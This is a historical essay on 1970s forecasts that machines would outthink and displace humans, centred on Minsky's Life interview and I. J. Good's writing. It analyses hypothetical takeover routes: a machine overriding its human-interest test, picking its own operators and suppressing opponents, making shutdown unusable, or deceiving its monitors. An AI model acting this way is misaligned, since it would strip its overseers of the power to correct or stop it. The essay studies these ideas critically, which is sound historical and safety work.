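# AI researchers' predictions in the 1970s that machines would surpass and displace humans

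## Artificial intelligence in 1970 and the forecasts already made

In the 1970s a few prominent researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publicly predicted that machines would soon outthink people, and that people might then lose control of them or be replaced by them. John McCarthy had coined the field's name only in 1955, and its best programs in 1970 could play board games, solve textbook mathematics problems and steer a robot among painted blocks. Writers have returned to these predictions ever since, some treating them as early insight into a danger and others as a cautionary tale about experts' timetables.

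Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the most quoted prediction, which Life magazine printed in November 1970. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, regarded AI as the next stage of evolution. His best-known remarks come from a 1979 history of AI by the science writer Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed the field's leading figures for it. Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student at Stanford University working on a robot vehicle, argued in a series of essays from 1975 to 1979 that robots would succeed humanity. Joseph Weizenbaum, who also worked at MIT, attacked such predictions in 1976.

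### The laboratories and their patron

Four American laboratories did much of the research in artificial intelligence. In September 1957 McCarthy and Minsky, both assistant professors of mathematics, started an Artificial Intelligence Project at MIT on a spoken agreement. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), they got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine in return for helping to supervise six graduate students. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (Carnegie Mellon University from 1967) in Pittsburgh. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and created a laboratory there. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in nearby Menlo Park, opened an AI centre in 1966 under Charles Rosen.

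Money from ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department (DARPA from 1972), turned these small groups into a discipline. ARPA opened an office for computing research in 1962 and from then on paid for most American work on AI. At MIT the money came through Project MAC, a project to let many users share one computer. Project MAC had $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of the ARPA office, justified the expense by pointing to future military command systems, but for ten or fifteen years the researchers could work more or less as they pleased. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, treats that freedom as the indispensable part of ARPA's contribution. Weizenbaum, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1983, put the agency's spending on all computer research at about $500 million.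 Depending so heavily on one funder may have given researchers a motive to make bold claims.

The field was still small. Edward Feigenbaum, who entered it in 1956, recalled that almost everyone knew almost everyone and that they all read each other's papers (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017, *Shakey*). A few researchers were especially influential, so journalists had good reason to report their predictions. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were all among the earliest winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize (*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Communications of the ACM).

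### What programs could do

Early AI researchers kept to tasks that needed no vision or physical manipulation, for practical reasons. To give a computer a picture in the early 1960s, a researcher had to take a photograph on film, make a print, fix it to a rotating drum and let a single light sensor read it point by point. Brooks, in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, gives this as the background to the field's choice of games, theorems, calculus and typed English, which all needed only a keyboard for input and a printer for output. The computers were also slow and had little memory by later standards. The largest machine that the manufacturer DEC could have sold SRI in 1966 did 250,000 additions a second and had about 150,000 bytes of memory.

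Programs performed best at games. Brad Darrach's Life article *Meet Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970) credited a checkers program with beating all but a few of the world's best players, and Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT, with outplaying some gifted amateurs. These claims call for caution because Darrach, a journalist, cited no match results, and the same sentence predicted that Mac Hack would probably beat the masters in four or five years. A computer first defeated the reigning world champion in a match in 1997. Game programs searched ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions, a method that did not work for problems without fixed rules.

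In mathematics the standard example was the Logic Theorist, which Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw had running by 1956. It found proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, using heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten the search for a proof but can fail. James Slagle later wrote a program that solved first-year calculus problems by transforming the symbols of a formula one step at a time until it reached an integral it already had stored. Both programs needed a person to state the problem in exactly the right notation.

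Computers handled ordinary language much less well. Some programs could solve algebra problems phrased as short English sentences, and SRI's robot could handle about 100 written words. In the autumn of 1970, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert began a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to convey that Mary had a little lamb but did not have it for lunch. The same article contains Minsky's famous prediction that a machine would read Shakespeare within three to eight years.

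### Shakey

SRI tried to combine these separate skills in one robot. In December 1965 the institute offered the military a programme of research on "intelligent automata" that could gather information in a hostile environment, a goal it set for 1970 to 1980. Between 1966 and 1972 it built Shakey, an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera and a range finder on top and bump detectors to register collisions. Shakey had no arm because its designers wanted the mechanics simple. A radio link connected it to a computer in another room, at first an SDS 940 and from 1970 a more powerful PDP-10.

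Shakey's surroundings made its task easier. The robot operated in half a dozen rooms that held only large geometric blocks, which the team had painted so that the edges would show up on a low-resolution camera. It estimated its position by counting the turns of its motors, and because errors in this method accumulate, it corrected the estimate by sighting on dark baseboards. Larry Roberts had shown at MIT in 1963 that a program could recover the edges of wooden blocks from a picture if someone lit the scene carefully. SRI's team had hoped to use existing vision programs of this sort, but they found little worth using and had to write much of their own.

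SRI photographed a typical performance by Shakey in October 1969. An operator typed an instruction to push a box off a platform. Shakey could not reach the box from the floor, so it located a ramp, pushed the ramp against the platform, rolled up it and pushed the box over the edge. No one had typed anything about the ramp, so the program had to work out that step itself.

STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), the planner that made Shakey important to other researchers, came a little later. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published it in 1971. STRIPS described the world as a list of logical statements, such as "this box is in that room" or "this door is open". Each action was defined by the conditions it required, the statements it would make false and the statements it would make true. In a toy example from Kuipers and colleagues, block A sits on block C and the goal is to have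 A on B. The move requires that nothing sits on A or B. Afterwards the program deletes "A is on C" and "B is clear", and adds "A is on B" and "C is clear". STRIPS planned by comparing the goal with the current description, picking an action that would reduce the difference, and treating any unmet condition of that action as a new goal. Another program, PLANEX, monitored the plan as it was carried out and could replan from the point where something went wrong, which happened often with a physical robot and real blocks.

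SRI finished a first version of the Shakey system in late 1969 and a second, with nearly all the software rewritten, by the end of 1971. The Life article appeared between the two. Shakey was the first mobile robot to perceive, plan and act, and programmers still use descendants of its planning and route-finding methods. It was also slow, and Feigenbaum doubted that it travelled a total of one kilometre over the whole project. Peter Hart, who helped build it, conceded that its abilities never reached the original aims.

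### Forecasts on record before 1970

The predictions of the 1970s combine three claims that need separate evidence. The first, equality, is that a machine will reach human equivalence, meaning the general mental ability of an ordinary person. The second, self-improvement, is that such a machine will make itself or its successors rapidly more capable. The third, displacement, is that people will lose control of the machines or lose their place as the leading intelligence on Earth, an outcome often called succession. Minsky's statement in Life contains all three claims in a few lines.

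These predictions do not follow from one another. An ordinary person cannot design a computer, so a machine that only equals an ordinary person may be unable to design a better one. A machine far more intelligent than its owners might still obey them. People could also hand their affairs over to machines that never improve themselves.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, moved almost directly from the idea that machines could equal humans to the idea that they would displace them. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes a 1951 talk in which he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He said little about how this would happen, except that machines could learn and sharpen their wits on one another. In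 a radio broadcast the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he said that even if people kept the machines subservient, say by switching off the power at strategic moments, the species should "feel greatly humbled". Displacement therefore already had two meanings for him, a loss of control and a loss of standing, and people could lose their standing even if they kept control.

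Simon and Newell predicted only that machines would equal humans, and they set a date. Simon read their joint address to a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and they published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. They also expected that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about programs. They said that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" these machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

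The evidence for this was thin, as the speakers partly admitted. Simon told the audience that successful programs of the right kind were "still very few". He described the Logic Theorist and a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and mentioned a computer in Illinois that composed music. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that the chess prediction took until 1997 to come true, forty years instead of ten. The National Research Council partly blames the way ideas reached the public, since researchers at MIT and Carnegie had "projected bold visions" that grew into excessive claims along the way. That explanation does not fit this case very well, because Simon and Newell published the ten-year deadlines themselves in a professional journal. The chess deadline had passed three years before Life sent a reporter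 to see Shakey.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic statement of machine self-improvement. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a lecture that IBM issued as a research report, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought people would then no longer need to work. Whether the result was Utopia or the extermination of the human race would, in his view, depend on the machines, and the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

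*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the better-known version of this forecast. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than any human could, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

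Much of the force of Good's argument comes from his definition. A machine that surpasses every human at everything intellectual must, by definition, surpass every human at designing machines. It remains open whether anyone can build the first such machine, and whether each redesign would bring enough improvement to make the next one possible. Good did not address the second question. He partly addressed the first in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, but he gave no calculation. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon after machines equal humans needs an assumption like this one, because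 it connects human equivalence to self-improvement.

Good was less sure about displacement than his word "unquestionably" might suggest. Citing an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, he proposed valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, but said that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the human race redundant. He was more confident about timing, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, in a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

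By 1970 Good also no longer trusted the power switch as a safeguard. In a paper of that year, which lukeprog excerpts, he imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, ensures they are well paid, favours older men who don't fear losing their jobs, and later replaces them all with robots. Good therefore thought it more important to watch the machine's "motivation" than to keep control of its power supply. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980, and he called for an association to start the discussion.

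## Minsky's warning that control might never be regained

Good's call for an association appeared in an academic journal of environmental studies. In November of the same year, a similar warning reached a much wider public in Life, a weekly picture magazine. Darrach's article, *Meet Shaky, the first electronic person*, combined a visit to SRI's robot with interviews at MIT and elsewhere. Nearly all the alarming statements in it come from people at MIT, and Minsky supplied the forecast and much of the argument about control.

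Darrach watched Shakey nudge the ramp until it lay flush against the platform, and he got gooseflesh when he decided that the robot was thinking what he was thinking. He judged that the task would have challenged a lively four-year-old, and he credited the machine with five human faculties: sensation, reason, language, memory and ego. (The "ego" was the program that started and stopped the others.) Readers therefore came to Minsky's forecast believing that SRI had already built something like a small child.

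### The forecast

Minsky told Darrach that in three to eight years, between 1973 and 1978, there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. This list is quite demanding, since a program written for any one of these tasks would be useless at the others. The machine would then "educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have "incalculable" powers. On this schedule, it would go from ordinary to superhuman intelligence in about a year, by around 1979 at the latest. No such machine appeared by any of these dates, and whether Minsky used these words was later disputed.

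Darrach checked the forecast with other people in the field. Many of them thought the timetable "somewhat wishful", and a common reply was "give us 15 years", which meant 1985. He reported that all of them nevertheless expected such a machine and agreed that it could start a third industrial revolution and wipe out war and poverty. He did not name them or say how many he had asked. The 15-year estimate changed only the date when a machine would equal an ordinary person. Darrach did not record whether anyone else believed that the machine would reach genius level a few months later.

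The agreement was also limited. Later in the article, Darrach conceded that many computer scientists regarded talk of autonomous computers as "cybernetic hoopla", though he described most of them as engineers preoccupied with hardware. Other experts doubted that circuits would ever reproduce the finer processes of the mind, but still expected computers to become autonomous.

### How people might lose control

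Right after the forecast, Minsky added that "man's limited mind" might be unable to control such machines. Darrach gave the reasons several pages later, after describing the benefits. Minsky thought that computers could take over routine work and tedious low-grade thinking, freeing billions of people to do much as they pleased. Herbert Simon was less sure, and warned that the work ethic might crumble too fast and leave masses of people to "the diseases of leisure".

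Darrach saw a greater danger in dependence. If someone had disconnected the computers of 1970, he wrote, the American telephone and power networks, the airlines, the mail, food distribution and the government bureaucracies would have faced complete breakdown. Western Europe and the Soviet Union would have suffered almost as badly. He expected the dependence to deepen, and in his account this happens without anyone deciding to give up power, because each office takes the efficient course. Doctors were already starting to rely on computer diagnosis. Economic planners would delegate more and more because the economy was becoming too complex for them. The Defense Department would let machines plan strategy and tactics because they were quicker and cheaper, and diplomats would defer to computers that predicted Russian policy by simulating the entire Soviet state.

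Minsky said that nothing would guarantee that such machines acted in people's interests unless people provided the guarantee. That would be hard, he said, because people had never managed to guarantee that their own decisions were in their own interests. An obvious safeguard was to program the computer to test every important decision for its value to human beings, but Darrach explained that an autonomous computer that could write programs could presumably write one that overrode the test. This would not require malice, he added, only "computer creativity overcoming external restraints".

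The researchers at Project MAC reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would soon lead to one able to design and build a computer far more intelligent than itself, "and so on indefinitely". This is Good's intelligence explosion, though Darrach did not mention Good. "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control," Minsky told Darrach. People could check on the machines from time to time, but Darrach reported that the larger computers were already difficult to monitor and that later ones might be far too complex.

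Darrach next asked why people could not just unplug the machine. Minsky compared switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy to cutting off the food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI, and that with the American system off, "they would have us at their mercy". His point was that nobody would dare to use the switch even if it worked, whereas Turing, in the broadcast quoted by Wilks, had supposed that people could use it.

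Minsky and Papert concluded that people had to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything essential to society's survival. If a computer that ran the economy or the nuclear defences ever put its own efficiency above its ethical obligation, it could destroy the social order, or humanity. In his most famous lines, Minsky said that once the computers had control, "we might never get it back". People would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

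In context, the lines describe what could happen if people handed over essential systems first and worked on control afterwards. Life's editors also used the remark about pets as a display heading, without that condition.

### The meat machine, the Pentagon and Quillian

The people at Project MAC expected that a machine more intelligent than its makers would badly shake the makers' sense of their own worth, even if machines never seized anything. Turing had described the same loss of standing. Darrach asked Minsky whether the human brain was now outmoded, and whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm. Minsky was smiling when he answered, "And why not?" and said that the brain was just a computer that "happens to be made out of meat".

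The phrase was common among his colleagues. Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that twenty years earlier they had spoken of replacing the human mind, a "meat machine", with more efficient electronic models, and of creating a new species for the planet. The remark is a weak argument for succession. If the brain is a computer, another computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, but it does not follow that anyone will build that computer soon, still less that people should be content to make way for it. Minsky's "why not?" seems at odds with his fear of losing control, and judging how seriously he meant either requires knowing about the man as well as the text.

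Darrach also asked about the Pentagon officials paying for most of the research. Minsky said he had warned them "again and again" that the field was entering "very dangerous country", and that they did not seem to understand. The claim rests on Minsky's word as Darrach reported it, since Darrach quoted no official. Darrach also recorded no proposal from Minsky to slow the work or do without the Pentagon's money.

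Unsettled, Darrach took his questions to Ross Quillian, a specialist in computer memory whom he considered one of the best-balanced men in the field, and hoped to be cheered up. Quillian said he hoped that people and the "ultimate machines" could work together without conflict. Darrach ended the article with Quillian saying that if they could not, people might have to choose sides, and that he knew his own loyalties went to "intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise".

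Quillian went further than Minsky did anywhere in the piece. While Minsky discussed what machines might do to people, Quillian said he was prepared to side with the machines against his own species. He gave no argument that loyalty should depend on intelligence rather than, say, the capacity to suffer or family ties. But he openly stated an attitude that Minsky only hinted at, so the article presents succession both as a catastrophe and as something a decent man could accept.

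### What Minsky had signed in 1966

Regardless of Darrach's accuracy, Minsky had already published part of the argument under his own name in "Artificial Intelligence," an article in the September 1966 issue of Scientific American. Nearly all of the article describes actual programs, and Minsky is candid about how little they could do. Bobrow's program Student, for example, solved algebra problems stated in simple English. Given a ship with a gross weight of 20,000 tons and a net weight of 15,000, Student could not work out the weight of the cargo. It asked the operator for help, and the operator typed that the cargo's weight is the difference between the two. Even then, Student reached the answer, 5,000 tons, only after assuming that "net weight" and "its net weight" were the same thing, and likewise for the gross weight.

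Minsky counted about 30 experiments at this general level, each limited to a narrow area. Researchers could not combine them into a more versatile program because the programs represented objects and concepts too differently to communicate. Some could learn in a modest sense, by remembering methods that had worked or adjusting their own settings, but none could make an important change to its own basic structure. The group at the Carnegie Institute had tried to get its General Problem Solver to improve its own descriptions of problems, but left the project unfinished when the parts of the system could not exchange information well enough.

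For real self-improvement, Minsky wrote, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and the ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. He saw "no inherent reason" why a machine could not have both. Given a model of its own workings, it could apply its problem-solving to itself. Once such programs existed, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He gave no date, writing that it was hard to say how close the threshold was.

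Minsky allowed that readers could reasonably doubt that machines would ever be intelligent. But he thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop", or to suppose that people would always be able to compete with them. He mentioned control only briefly, saying that whether or not people could keep "some sort of control of the machines, assuming that we would want to", the presence of superior beings would utterly change what people did and hoped for.

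The signed 1966 article gives the better account of how the runaway starts, because it begins when a program can improve itself. In Life it begins at human equivalence, which need not bring any ability to design a better machine. Life also has the machine "educate itself", but a machine that read a library in a week would know a great deal and might be no better at thinking than before. However, the 1966 article does not mention growing dependence or a Soviet rival, explain why people might fail to keep control, or give a timetable. Another contributor to the same issue, writing about information retrieval, saw no reason to expect that computers would soon have "the equivalent of a college education".

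Two years later the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke brought Minsky's closing passage to a larger audience by quoting it at length in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968). He left out the sentence in which Minsky accepted that scepticism was reasonable, marking the omission only with dots. Clarke called "assuming that we would want to" an ominous phrase and complained that hardly any study of computers and society had faced the problem behind it. He also went further than Minsky, predicting that machines would improve themselves in a kind of chain reaction, with computer generations that might last only a few months, until the ultraintelligent machine arrived. The "few months" in Life had therefore already appeared in print, though nothing shows that Minsky took the figure from Clarke.

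Clarke likewise repeated Good's line about the last invention but dropped the proviso about docility. Good had added, in a passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, that people seldom raised the matter outside science fiction. Clarke was fairly cheerful. He expected people and machines to live side by side for centuries, rather as the Amish live within modern Pennsylvania, and he thought the machines might eventually leave for the galaxy. Yet he closed with a Fredric Brown story in which a supercomputer, asked whether there is a God, first makes sure that people no longer control its power supply and then replies, "Now there is." Playboy had published the idea of a useless off switch two years before Life did.

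In 2016 Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprinted the passage but cut the same concession and the sentence about how hard it was to judge the distance to the threshold. Both cuts make Minsky sound surer than he was. "Veiled" fairly describes what he wrote about control, since he raised the question without answering it.

### Good on the power switch

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. He expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, much later than Minsky had predicted in *Life*. In a passage quoted by lukeprog, Good argued that even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to think about them. Someone who thought Minsky's dates absurd could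 still accept this argument.

Good's objection to the power switch also differs from Minsky's. In Life, people leave the machine on because they need it, whereas in Good's story the machine picks its own operators, so nobody is left who would turn it off. Once the robots are in place, the machine has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Since all this starts with advice on hiring, even a machine that could only make recommendations might escape control if people followed them. Minsky's version has the advantage of not requiring the machine to want anything. Good's machine has to want to stay on, or at least act as if it did, and he did not explain where this wish would come from. He did see that the outcome depended on it, and he compared the need to watch a machine's motives to the need to watch politicians.

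Minsky and Good also differed about remedies. Minsky and Papert told Darrach that people must solve the control problem first, but the article does not suggest who should do this or how. Good, by contrast, had his association and his deadline of 1980. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised cooperation between nations. Minsky treated the rivalry with the Soviet Union as fixed and believed it made the switch unusable, whereas Good thought computers might help to end the rivalry.

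Good had thought harder than Quillian about what would be lost if machines replaced people. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, their society might be complex and interesting with no one there to be interested. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero. He still preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he gave those a negative value. Good saw no value in intelligence without consciousness, whereas Quillian would have sided with intelligence in any medium.

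### The premises of the argument

The argument is strongest without the dates and with Good's point about the operators added. It then has five premises:

- Capability: engineers will build machines that match people in general ability, and these will lead to machines that far surpass them.
- Dependence: governments and companies will put such machines in charge of systems that they cannot stop without disaster.
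- Override: a machine that writes its own programs can cancel an instruction to serve human interests, and at some point one will.
- Opacity: the people responsible will not notice in time.
- No exit: when they do notice, switching off will cost more than they can bear, or the machine will have removed those who would do it.

People could therefore lose control permanently even if no person or machine intended it. Minsky claimed only that this might happen, so the premises need only be likely enough together to justify guarding against it, which is a much weaker requirement than the forecast has to meet.

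Dependence is the best-supported claim in the Life article, because Darrach could point to networks that already relied on computers to keep accounts, route calls and print bills. But he cited only the expectations of unnamed experts for the further step from relying on many such machines to obeying one intelligent machine. A writer named Cade had given a better reason in 1966, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. Cade argued that a government would get poor advice from its machine if it restricted what the machine could know, but would in effect surrender to the machine's judgement if it lifted the restrictions. Yet any nation led by a superior intelligence would quickly dominate the others, so the major nations would have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" or submit to nations that already had.

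Darrach's article confidently describes what machines could do and gives examples. One program, asked to imitate a banker's choice of shares, picked the same stock in 21 cases out of 25. A computer then being planned would store more than a trillion bits, which was one estimate of the human brain's capacity. But storage is a poor measure of intelligence, and Darrach wrote that good programming was more important than hardware. His account of language also counts against the forecast, because no program could learn by browsing through a book and computers had trouble telling spoken words from noise.

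His evidence for self-improvement was the work of the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford. They had grown tired of writing a new program for each problem in chemistry, so they gave a computer general rules for writing such programs itself. Lederberg was convinced that the method would work in any field. This was an early success in one science, and people had supplied the rules. An endless spiral would require a program that could redesign the part of itself that does the designing, which is far beyond what this one did. Darrach relied on the men at Project MAC for his claim of such a spiral and, like Good, did not show that each step would make the next one possible.

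By definition, a machine that can change all of its own programs can change the one that protects people. Engineers might keep that program somewhere the machine cannot alter it, but Darrach did not discuss this possibility. He also said little about why a machine would change the program. Peter Ossorio, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, told him that any system has free will if it does one thing after another and has more options than it can use. Shakey already had free will by that definition, but the definition does not help predict which options it would take. The example of the machine that rates efficiency above ethics suggests a better reason. If its task is to run an economy efficiently, a test that blocks efficient decisions is an obstacle, so the machine has a reason to remove the test even without any ill will toward people. Darrach mentioned this only in half a sentence.

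Darrach gave little evidence that computers would become too opaque to monitor, and he named none that its operators had failed to monitor. His closest example was a simulated patient written by Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst at Stanford. It had so many possible reactions that Colby could never be sure what it would decide, but he could read the decision once the program had made it. A government that could do the same with a computer that planned its economy might catch a bad decision before acting on it. To defeat that safeguard, the machine would have to decide too fast for anyone to check, decide in terms no one could follow, or deceive the people checking it. Darrach suggested something like the second when he wrote of machines too complex to keep track of.

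Minsky's case against the off switch shows that using it would be disruptive, but not that people would refuse to use it. A country convinced that its defence computer was about to destroy it would accept almost any disruption, so the premise that there is no way out depends on the computer's opacity, or on Good's hand-picked operators. Minsky gave no source for his estimate that the Russians were three years behind, and he did not mention that they would have the same trouble with their own machines. The rivalry also makes his and Papert's advice harder to follow. By his estimate, a government that kept its computers out of power until it had solved the control problem would have about three years before the other side caught up.

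## Whether Life magazine quoted Minsky correctly

Readers can judge the argument about control on its premises, whoever made it, but the Life article is good evidence of what Minsky believed in 1970 only if Darrach quoted him accurately. Darrach mentioned no tape recording and is the only source for most of what he quoted. Histories of AI commonly note that Minsky later said Life had misquoted him. They link this complaint to the forecast of three to eight years, and it is unclear whether he also disowned the remarks about losing control.

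The warning can still be attributed to Minsky if he rejected only the forecast. If he rejected the whole interview, the warning's most famous wording can't be attributed to him, but his signed 1966 article still contains the core of it. His denial also needs support from other evidence, because after 1978 he had an obvious reason to disown a forecast whose deadline had passed, while nothing had happened to make the warning embarrassing.

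### Complaints about the article

Peter Hart, who helped build Shakey, recalled in a paper by Kuipers and colleagues that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". His example was the subtitle about a machine with a mind of its own, which Life's editors may have written. Hart remembered Darrach as one of those who feared that machines might take over the world. He put the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that AI was impossible in principle, at the other extreme. Hart's complaint, made 45 years later, was a mild one about tone, and he did not dispute any quotation.

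McCorduck made a harsher judgement much earlier, in the contents pages of her 1979 history *Machines Who Think*. She wrote that Shakey "rolled into the hearts and fears of millions" thanks to "some scurrilous publicity". She did not name Life there, but it is the obvious candidate. "Scurrilous" suggests something worse than excitement, though her criticism is again about the coverage of the robot, not of Minsky.

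Bertram Raphael had more reason than most to object, because Darrach named him, Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson as the three heads of the Shakey project and reported that all three said the robot was capable of far more sophisticated routines than the one Darrach had watched. Raphael published his own history of Shakey in 1976. The summary of it on the robot-history page *1967* covers two software versions, a last public demonstration in the summer of 1973 and the robot's retirement, and contains no complaint about Life.

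### Errors that the record can catch

Some of the article's mistakes are easy to check. Darrach wrote that "Ronald Turing" had proved 33 years earlier that a computer, like a brain, could process any kind of information. Turing's first name was Alan. He proved that one general machine, given the right instructions, could do the work of any other machine of its kind, but his proof did not cover brains.

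Darrach also described Shakey rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour while he and a scientist hurried to keep up. If Edward Feigenbaum is right that the robot probably never covered a kilometre in total, all its driving would have taken less than ten minutes at that speed. Feigenbaum, a well-informed outsider, was guessing, and the motors may have managed a short burst. But he also said, in Kuipers and colleagues, that the project's own film showed a robot "slowly and laboriously computing models of its environment" before it crossed one large room. That fits badly with Darrach's account of a brisk search through four rooms, in which the longest pause he mentioned was about five seconds.

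The robot did perform the feat at the centre of the scene. SRI's photographs of it, reproduced on *1967*, predate the article by more than a year. Bill Gates, who had been inspired by the film and visited the laboratory as a schoolboy in 1971, later recalled that the robot had decided to move things around so that it could go up a ramp. A film with the waiting cut out would look much like the scene in Life, although Darrach wrote as an eyewitness.

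The passage about the Moon is a more serious distortion. Darrach wrote that Shakey, "armed with the right devices" and programmed in advance, could travel about the Moon for months without direction from Earth, gather rocks, drill cores and decide to lay plank bridges over crevices. Shakey had no arm and its computer stood in another room, so it would have had to be mostly rebuilt to do this. In its 1965 proposal, SRI had offered only the first steps towards machines that could scout on their own.

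An undated caption reproduced on *1967* suggests how the claim may have arisen. It says scientists at the institute thought machines like Shakey could "someday" explore dangerous environments such as Mars. Darrach's sentence contains much the same idea without the "someday". Feigenbaum noted in Kuipers and colleagues that the rovers on Mars were still only semiautonomous when he spoke in 2015.

Two other passages have the same fault. Darrach wrote that Shakey's makers could teach it to recognise a familiar human face every time "merely by adding a few equations". The team's best results in computer vision were methods for finding lines in a picture and for dividing it into regions of similar appearance, and both methods suited painted blocks.

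Darrach also wrote that when somebody moved the platform, the robot found it again and kept pushing the ramp. Kuipers and colleagues trace this persistence to lists of conditions and actions that the program kept rereading until something worked, and to the replanning program PLANEX. Both belonged to the second version of the software, which SRI had not finished when the article appeared. The first version may have had some cruder way of recovering, but if it didn't, Darrach mistook a planned feature for one that already worked.

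Apart from the careless mistake in Turing's name, the errors all make the robot seem more capable than it was, usually by dropping a condition or describing a future ability as a present one. A reporter who makes such errors could easily turn a joking or conditional estimate into a deadline, but he would be less likely to make up an argument about food supplies, Soviet computers and the off switch. Most of the errors are in Darrach's own narration, however, and he may have misunderstood the robot but still quoted Minsky correctly.

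### Whether Minsky gave the dates

The best evidence against the dates is Minsky's own earlier forecast. American Heritage (2001) quotes him as saying in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, which points to the 1990s. If he gave Darrach the forecast printed in Life, he had cut that estimate to between three and eight years and expected machines to reach genius level a few months later. Nothing that happened between 1967 and 1970 obviously called for so large a change, though he may have changed his mind anyway.

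The article also contains evidence against the quoted figure of three to eight years. If Minsky and Papert's two-year project on nursery rhymes succeeded on time, researchers would have between one and six years left to get from "Mary had a little lamb" to Shakespeare, car repair and office politics. An optimist might have believed this was possible, but it fits poorly with Papert's remark about the lamb.

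Electronics (1967), a trade magazine, reported that Minsky generally avoided the word "robot" because of its science-fiction associations and liked to call his own machine a "visually controlled manipulator". This wariness of sensational language is weak evidence that Life misquoted him, because someone careful about naming his equipment can still make reckless predictions about its future. He had also written of "superior beings" in Scientific American only a year before the Electronics report.

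Some evidence favors Darrach. He took the forecast to other researchers and printed their doubts. "Give us 15 years" makes sense only as a reply to a shorter estimate, so he had probably given them one. Inventing it would have been risky, because the field was small and any of them might have known Minsky and checked. However, he didn't name them, so nobody can ask them what figure he mentioned. He also printed details that made the story less dramatic, including the machines' trouble telling words from noise.

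Minsky may also have said the words without meaning them, in which case the quotation could be accurate and he could still have felt misrepresented. In *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, Horgan recalled that before he profiled Minsky in 1993, a former associate pleaded with him not to take advantage of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised him to ask Minsky whether he meant what he said. Darrach wrote that Minsky delivered the forecast with "quiet certitude", but Minsky would have looked the same if he had been joking with a straight face. Darrach did not say that he had asked Minsky whether he meant it.

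### Grading the quotations

The grades below estimate how likely it is that Minsky told Darrach the substance of each remark. "Well supported" means that Minsky published the same idea or that his colleagues commonly expressed it. "Plausible" means that the remark fits his known views but Darrach is the only source for it.

| Statement in Life | Grade | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The spiral of self-improvement could get out of control | Well supported | Darrach's notes, for the wording |
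| Limited human minds may be unable to control such machines | Well supported | Darrach's notes, for the wording |
| The brain is a computer made of meat | Well supported | Notes that show which question he was answering |
| Machines dehumanised people but could rehumanise them | Plausible | Darrach's notes |
| People must solve the control problem before they hand over essential systems | Plausible | Papert's papers, since Darrach credited both men |
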